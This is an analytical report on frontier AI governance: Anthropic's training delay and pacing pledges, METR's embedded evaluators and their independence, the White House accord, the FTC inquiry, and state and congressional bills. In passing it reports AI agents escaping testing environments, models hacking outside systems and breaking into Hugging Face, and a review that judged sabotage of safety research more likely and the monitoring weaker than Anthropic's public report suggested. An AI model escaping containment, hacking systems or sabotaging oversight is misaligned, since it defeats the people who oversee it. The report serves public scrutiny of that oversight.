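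The proposal would impose a waiting period after a company finishes a significantly more capable model. Until the period ends, the company could not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. The wait would give researchers time to find the model's faults before it is used to develop its successor. A company could try to escape the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significant". Lifland's estimate of the rule's effect assumes that it would cover every small improvement, which he says is a generous assumption.

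Several of the principles reverse positions in Anthropic's leaked October draft bill. Amodei asked for licensed testers instead of self-certified ones, and for the government to have the power to block models through a defined administrative process instead of a court order. He also wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Critics of the draft had asked for much of this. What Anthropic's lobbyists now ask Congress for will be better evidence of the company's position than the essay.

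Amodei also answered part of Sacks's complaint by writing that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with the new law. An approval process would therefore not replace product liability. Sacks's objection to any approval process applies even more strongly to the November plan, because it would let the government stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. Amodei also asked for the evaluators to be compulsory, which would add the legal force Karpf had found missing, although Anthropic was still the one proposing the rules.

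Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), strongly agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability, though he called liability vital but not enough on its own. He objected mainly to the strategy behind the essay. Amodei says Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which good practices at a successful company attract staff and customers and push competitors to copy them. Mowshowitz accepted that this happens, but thought that Anthropic's "top" was still "woefully inadequate" and that a company trying to lead on good practices also speeds up the race to superintelligence. He also complained that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small.

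Lifland disagreed with the fifth principle. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than let models pass whenever their safety has improved enough. A cap has the advantage that inspectors can measure computing power, whereas experts still disagree about how to tell whether a powerful model is safe.

### What Anthropic did alone, and what it cost

Amodei announced a set of voluntary steps in the same essay, which Parekh says he described as experiments and not as permanent commitments:

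- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make later models more capable. Safety and security staff may use it at once.
- Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.
- Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including some of the most senior leaders.
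- The company set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.
- It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had", according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

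Anthropic's six-week delay went beyond its obligations under its February safety policy, which apply only if it has a clear lead or every competitor has strong safeguards. Amodei's account of how close the companies are makes a clear lead doubtful. The delay is therefore evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic loosened its old promise because it never meant to stop for anything. Anthropic also delayed despite having once said that doing so would mostly change which company was ahead.

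Anthropic has said what it is giving up in time and staff, but not in money. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in such a close race. The 100 staff are about 2% of Anthropic's July workforce, but a much larger share of the people who can build a frontier model. The lost revenue is hard to estimate, because customers keep paying for existing models. At August's rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.5 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised revenue by a fifth (an invented figure), releasing it six weeks late costs about $1.5 billion in sales. The pause in releases adds to that for as long as it lasts. There may be smaller losses too, since The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the September pledges had worried some companies that depend on these models.

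Investors did not act as though the steps were expensive. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, and rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Shareholders may have thought a safer company was less likely to suffer a disaster or a crackdown, or they may have bought for unrelated reasons. Anthropic also had its reputation to consider. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted growing criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. A company that cared only about profit could therefore have taken some of these steps, but it could not have known beforehand that the market would approve, and it would have been reluctant to give up half its lead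 and move its best engineers.

The steps seem to help safety much less than they hurt Anthropic. Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate how long each step would delay the point when AI fully automates AI research and the later point when it can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, as proposed for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
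| Wait of 14 days, if kept up as progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The group estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's researchers would keep working during the delay and start the training run with better methods. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges and depend on assumptions about a kind of progress nobody has yet observed. Still, they show how a delay can cost a company a lot of money with almost no benefit to anyone else.

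The 14-day wait is the easier step to criticise, because Amodei himself recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now wrote that Amodei was offering to slow to 85. Häggström assumed that six more generations of Claude remained before AI reached a critical level, which he considered optimistic, and the waits would then add up to 84 days.

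Amodei can answer that a company would soon lose its lead if it had to wait a long time and its competitors did not, and that the rule is meant for everyone. That explains why Anthropic chose a shorter wait than the law would set, but not why it chose 14 days instead of 30. He said the company might lengthen the wait. Lifland, who wants far more, thought the experiment worthwhile partly because it lets a company practise the method before a law requires it.

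Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic will soon face another such choice. It has said that it will extend the training delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by January, and its own managers will decide whether it is. Outsiders could learn much more from that decision if the company published its standard beforehand.

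## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

Since October 2026, six outsiders have had enough access to Anthropic to form their own opinion of its safety work, so its managers will not be the only people able to judge that work in January. The six work for METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. If METR is independent, its reports can let the public rely less on Anthropic's word. Critics say METR is too close to the company for its reports to do this.

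### What METR and Accenture may see and publish

Amodei had promised embedded evaluators in his September essay. On 15 October, Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Instead it would show the information to outsiders, who would publish their conclusions.

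The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR's team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, so it can watch models during training and see how safeguards work in practice. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and the internal design of its models. It says the design rarely matters for judging risk, and that evaluators who also work with other companies could leak it by accident. This caution is reasonable because METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

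METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can make it remove information that falls into predefined categories, and has the final say on what falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Readers could therefore learn that the two disagreed without being able to tell who was right.

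Anthropic has a second, very different partner, the consulting firm Accenture. On 18 September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluations. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet.

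Accenture also has a business reason to want Claude to do well. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture employees would train to use Claude and the two companies would fund a centre to design products for Accenture's clients. A damaging report on Claude would make those products harder to sell. This conflict of interest would remain even if somebody else paid for the evaluations.

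Accenture has less freedom to publish than METR. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. It chooses what evaluators in the lowest tier see and must approve anything they publish. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far, and Anthropic says its other partners have more limited information and publication rights. One of these partners, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed part of an earlier risk report under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication. SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions, and agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

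### METR's money

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It relies on donors, and said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic says independent evaluators should also not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Its definition of independence does not cover shares owned by an evaluator's donors.

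Much of the criticism concerns those donors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, citing its funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of non-profit work on AI, and its largest backers are investors in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off in 2023. METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14% of it.

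Gyges also points out that Holden Karnofsky, who defended Anthropic's revised safety policy, used to run Coefficient Giving and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This ties Anthropic closely to the funder but does not give Karnofsky any control over METR.

Bass (2026), a commentator on X, goes much further. He says that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, owns Anthropic shares that have risen in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He concludes that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic and is "on Anthropic's payroll". The payroll claim is wrong, because METR takes no fees from Anthropic. The $7.7 billion figure is Bass's own. American private foundations must publish tax returns listing their investments, but the 2026 returns are not due until 2027, so the public will have to wait to check the figure unless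 the foundation publishes it sooner.

If the figure is right and a damning report cut Anthropic's value by 5%, the foundation would lose $385 million on paper, more than five times what METR raised in those six months. That interest is large enough for METR to disclose in every report on Anthropic. But it would influence METR's findings only if the foundation pressured METR or if METR's staff softened their work to please the foundation, and Bass offers no example of either. The foundation can also use its shares only to pay for its charitable work, so a rise in their value doesn't make METR's staff rich.

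Gyges also objects to AI companies giving METR free tokens, the units in which they sell access to their models, and says these are worth millions of dollars. An evaluator needs to run a model to test it, just as a bank examiner needs to read the bank's books, and nobody thinks the examiner should pay for that. The tokens are a bigger problem if METR also uses them for unrelated research that it would otherwise have to pay for. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that companies had provided computing credits to support its research on evaluation, so the benefit goes beyond testing a particular model for its maker.

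### Jobs and friendships

METR's staff could gain more from Anthropic than METR itself does. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month, or has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no.

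One of the evaluators on METR's main assessment of Anthropic, published in November, was discussing a job with the company. METR answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's disclosures, which included them even though the checklist did not ask. But disclosure only warns readers about a conflict, and METR could have removed the evaluator from the project.

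Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with scientific journals such as *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He also cites a METR employee who had come from OpenAI and contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention his old job. A four-year rule would have covered that job, but it would also cover a large share of the people who know how frontier companies work, so a rule requiring disclosure would be easier to follow than one banning them.

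AEF-1 also forbids a company from controlling its own evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in the start-up Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but allows the arrangement. Nobody has shown that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, an assessor partly owned by a competitor may have a reason to be harsh, and a standard written to prevent leniency can easily fail to address that.

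METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that accountants would have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and thinks METR would probably fail that test. Gyges does not identify any evaluator with such a relationship, so the comparison is a reason to ask METR about these relationships but does not show that they exist.

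The new arrangement will probably strengthen these ties, because the six evaluators now sit among the people they assess. Anthropic keeps them apart from the rest of METR to protect its secrets, but that doesn't protect their judgment from friendships with Anthropic's staff. Evaluators could understate a danger to avoid embarrassing people they like, or overestimate it because they share their friends' fears. People who fear a reckless company have reason to worry about understatement, while David Sacks and others who think the whole community exaggerates the risks have reason to worry about overestimation.

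### What METR has said about Anthropic

METR's publications are the best test of whether these ties have made it lenient. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

METR made its sharpest criticism in May. In a February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR explains in its updated review. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim. It judged the sample too small and the questions too crude, and noted that Anthropic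 had counted one missing answer as a no. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and no one had publicly reported such automation. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. METR also reviewed Anthropic's revised version, but recommended that readers use its review of the original.

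*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, covered the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the wishes of their users or developers. It came out five days after Anthropic announced the new terms but was conducted under the old ones, which allowed Anthropic to block the review or remove any part of it, though Anthropic removed nothing. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also doubted that the methods in Anthropic's risk report would have reliably detected a high risk.

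METR had read the private version of Anthropic's report, which contained real examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring system responded. According to 春夏冬, these examples convinced METR that two ways for models to sabotage safety research were more likely than the public version implied, and that the monitoring was weaker. METR asked Anthropic to publish four of the things it had left out.

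METR released two more publications on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The other was a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated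 a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic had probably doubled the speed at which it was improving its models on well-specified tasks.

The difference matters because Anthropic's promises to delay can apply once AI progress reaches double its normal rate. Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to that threshold. Both here and in the October review, an outsider who saw the private report found the situation more worrying than the public version suggested. The public would not have known that without METR, and Anthropic deserves some credit for choosing to show METR the evidence.

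The record is good evidence against the claim that METR is merely Anthropic's mouthpiece. But in each of these reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. An evaluator that feared losing access might criticise a company's reasoning and still accept its conclusion. An honest evaluator would do the same if the conclusion was right, so the reviews don't show which kind of evaluator METR is. METR's statement that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold is stronger evidence of independence, since an evaluator anxious to please could have left that question open.

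### Redactions and revocable access

Readers could not check much of the November assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

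That is a legitimate reason, and in this case withholding the details serves both Anthropic's commercial interest and safety, because details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help careless competitors do it too. But the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR said that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts would be especially useful when evidence is this ambiguous, but they cannot see it. The public therefore has to take METR's word for its conclusion. METR's word is stronger evidence than Anthropic's, because METR has much less to gain, but weaker than data that anyone could examine.

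METR also described a broader redaction right than the one Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic had described narrow, predefined categories of redaction in October, but in the November assessment it could redact any information that was not public.

METR depends on Anthropic for access to its unreleased models and internal records, which METR cannot get elsewhere. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic could throw them out if they don't "play nice". But after METR published its harsh review in May, Anthropic gave it more access in October. Anthropic's executives, however, were then asking Congress to require embedded evaluators everywhere, so expelling their first ones would have been embarrassing. The risk of expulsion will be greater if METR ever concludes that a valuable new model is too dangerous to use.

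METR could publish that conclusion, but it could not stop Anthropic from using or releasing the model. Timing also limits METR's influence. The November review of the July models came out about 16 weeks after the date it assessed. METR does some work earlier, such as testing Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release. The embedded team should be able to warn Anthropic sooner, though a private warning puts less pressure on the company than a public one.

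### Banks, auditors and Enron

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Gyges objects, as Karpf did, that bank supervisors have the force of government behind them, and calls the comparison a "malicious lie". Gyges is right about the difference but offers no evidence that Amodei meant to deceive anyone. METR had earlier tried to prevent this confusion, saying in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it did not claim to have audited companies or to provide meaningful oversight.

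The table compares METR's position with those of two kinds of outside examiner under American law.

| | METR at Anthropic | Bank examiner | Auditor of a public company's accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | Donors, with free use of models from AI companies | Regulators, which raise much of their money through compulsory fees | The company, through a committee of its board |
| Taking a job with the company | Disclosed in November, while talks were under way | Senior examiners must usually wait a year | Audit staff must wait a year for top financial posts |
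| Who can end the examination | Anthropic | The regulator | The company, which must tell investors |
| What the public sees | METR's own report, after any redactions | Very little, because examination reports are confidential | A published opinion on the accounts |
| Power over the company | None | Regulators can order it to stop unsafe practices | Can refuse to approve the accounts |

METR has the least formal power of the three, but it can tell the public more than a bank examiner can. The bank examiner's findings can stay secret because the regulator can act on them. METR has no power to act on its findings, so its only real influence comes from publishing them, and each important redaction reduces that influence more than it would reduce a regulator's.

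Gyges also objects that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to watch a company of Anthropic's size. Six evaluators for about 5,400 employees is one for every 900. By a New York Times count in 2012, about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, which had roughly 260,000 employees, or one for every 2,400. Most of those employees had nothing to do with risky trading, so the comparison makes METR's coverage look better than it is, but it shows that six people are not obviously too few. The JPMorgan examiners had legal authority, but they did not notice the problem in time to prevent the bank's London office from losing about $6 billion on complicated trades that year.

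Company auditing shows what can go wrong when an examiner depends on its client. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. When an Andersen partner objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the work.

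Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had more reason to protect its reputation than to please Enron. But the partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did. Similarly, METR may hardly need Anthropic's goodwill, while one of its evaluators may hope for a job at Anthropic that pays several times as much. Looking only at METR's donors would not reveal this conflict of interest.

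Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and creating a public board to inspect auditors. Rules already barred auditors from close business partnerships with those companies. Accenture's joint venture with Anthropic would probably disqualify it from auditing Anthropic's accounts, but no law prevents it from evaluating Anthropic's models. Accenture began as Andersen's consulting business, but it separated before Enron collapsed and had no part in Enron's audit.

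### Strengthening the arrangement

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. They range from examining an AI system for a limited time to checking a company continuously, with methods that would still work if it tried to deceive the auditors. METR's team has the continuing access that the higher levels require. But Anthropic decides which information to withhold and which findings to redact, so the public still relies on its good faith.

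Anthropic's final say over redactions is the easiest weakness to fix. A neutral expert, bound to secrecy, could read the full report and decide whether each disputed passage belongs to an agreed category. The expert could also tell the public whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion. This would protect Anthropic's secrets just as well, except that one more person would see them.

METR's access would be more secure under a fixed contract, say for two years, that Anthropic could end only for a serious breach such as a leak. A rule could also require evaluators to leave the team as soon as they start talking to Anthropic about a job, and to wait a year before joining the company. METR could adopt the first requirement immediately. The waiting period might make recruitment harder, because METR competes with the companies it evaluates for the same small group of experts.

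Anthropic is right that pooled or public funding would be better than paying evaluators itself. If the government charged each frontier company a hypothetical 0.1% of its revenue, Anthropic would pay about $65 million a year at its August revenue level, nearly as much as METR raised in six months. A public body would then choose the evaluators, and a company could not punish one by withholding payment. But the body might choose badly, or favour evaluators who agreed with the government of the day, so it would be safer to fund several evaluators. Anthropic says it eventually wants more than one evaluator with METR's level of access.

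More evaluators would help less if they all used different tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require a model's weights. Hugging Face was in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, so it would benefit from wider access, but her point is correct. Two teams inside Anthropic could run the same test separately and publish whether their results matched, even if they could not publish the details.

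None of these changes would let an evaluator stop a dangerous model. No one elected METR, a private non-profit, to hold that power, so it makes more sense for evaluators to report to a government that can act within legal limits. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence. Anthropic could give up the final say over what METR must redact without a government's help.

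## The White House accord and the government's claim to oversee AI

A government can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, which no private evaluator can do, and voters can remove politicians who misuse that power. OpenAI accepts much of this argument. Its June 2026 proposal for federal regulation, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, favours "democratic processes" and lists resources that only the federal government has, including access to classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

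These are good reasons to give the job to a government. They don't show that the present American government is doing it well. Its best-known attempt is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.)

### What the companies promised

The accord is one page of text, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and a page of signatures. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

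The text calls for "four layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. *Internal controls*: the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
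2. *An internal team*: staff check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An outside auditor or evaluator*: an independent organisation assesses whether the controls work.
4. *A board committee*: independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to the accord, it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law over time.

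The accord sets no maximum level of risk. If an auditor finds that the controls on a model have failed, the company should fix them promptly, but it does not have to stop training or using the model in the meantime. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

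The board committee may be a weaker check than it sounds. Zuckerberg promised that the companies' boards would "independently review" the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Read the deal*). But he controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

### Who checks, and what "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Within days he put four officials in charge of a Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force has no budget and no legal powers, so it cannot fine a company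 or demand its records.

The task force has nonetheless made the accord more specific. In October it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for what *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord". Companies are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The public will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by the end of the month, but it will take longer to find out how good the auditor is.

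A company that breaks a morally binding promise risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which could be expensive. The administration had already restricted one of Anthropic's models and tried to cut the company off from military contractors. But such punishment depends on what officials think of a company. A company may have little to fear from breaking the accord if Trump likes it, and may suffer despite keeping every promise if he doesn't.

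The accord may also have some legal force that its text doesn't mention. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission might have a case for deception, though it would need to show that the claim was likely to matter to those customers.

### Responsibility or self-regulation

The administration argues that companies should be responsible for their own products. The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks said the signatories were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump feared that rules would hold back a technology in which America leads China, and said he would "never stifle" its growth.

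There is a sensible case for this approach, because the companies understand their own models best and a voluntary agreement can start quickly. Six companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown, and they should have auditors before Congress has voted on a frontier AI law. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and pointed out that companies also need to innovate in safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

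His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", so he and the critics describe the accord in similar terms but disagree about whether self-policing works.

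On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second layer, an internal team, does little good if executives ignore it. But the day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which suggests that, at least after an embarrassing summer, internal controls sometimes work.

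Wang and colleagues checked the companies' earlier voluntary commitments to the Biden White House and found published evidence for only about half of what they looked for. Some of the accord's steps repeat what its signatories already did or had promised. Anthropic, for example, had announced outside evaluators before it signed, so signing committed it to little that was new. Amodei called the accord "a start".

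### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony, and ask a court to enforce its demands. It opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026, after AI agents escaped from their testing environments. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that later that month the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

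The inquiry could produce evidence that the companies would never volunteer, but the commission has limited power to act on it. For a first offence, it can usually obtain only an order requiring a company to change its conduct. The company faces fines if it breaks the order. No law gives the commission a general power to approve AI models before release.

Ferguson's two jobs also conflict. He is investigating companies that he is supposed to work with as a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, and he was present when they signed the accord. A company might reasonably wonder whether cooperating with the Force would help it with the commission. The commission is less independent of the president than it used to be, because Trump removed its two Democratic members in 2025.

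According to Stan, Ferguson's inquiry also covers METR. METR has studied the incidents closely, so the commission has good reason to ask what it knows. But METR is small, and answering a federal inquiry takes time and lawyers. Questions that go beyond what the commission needs could discourage small evaluators from examining the next incident, much as OpenAI's subpoenas burdened its critics.

### New York and Illinois

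States have gone further than Washington in writing binding rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the developers.

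Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028.

The Illinois audits resemble the accord's third layer. But while a company could quietly let its auditor's contract lapse under the accord, doing so would break the law in Illinois from 2028. The accord takes effect at least a year earlier, so the voluntary auditors may be the only ones in 2027.

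Neither state has created an agency that must approve a model before its release. Like California's SB 53, their laws mostly make companies disclose what they do and check whether they do it. Each state's success therefore also depends on how well it carries out its law. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, examines California's experience with this (Ziosi, 2026).

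### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model.

| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
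| Sponsor | Trump and six companies | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests or audits | Auditors the companies choose | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Can officials block a model? | No | Yes | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes |
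| Other main features | No penalties | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Binding standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, and limits on the growth of capabilities |

The FRONTIER Act requires the least of the three. It would let a regulator block a model, but it would not set a fixed federal safety standard for companies to meet beforehand. That leaves room for methods to improve, though a company might not know what would get its model blocked.

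Under the MONITOR Act, no company could release an advanced model without approval, so a slow regulator could delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Sacks's objection to a "DMV for AI" applies most directly to this bill. However, Hashim and colleagues observe that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If officials already influence which models come out, companies and the public would at least know the rules if they were set out in law.

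The SAFE AI Act is the strongest bill. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, which matters because the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, make companies limit how fast capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight. Officials could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research, the danger that led Amodei to propose a speed limit.

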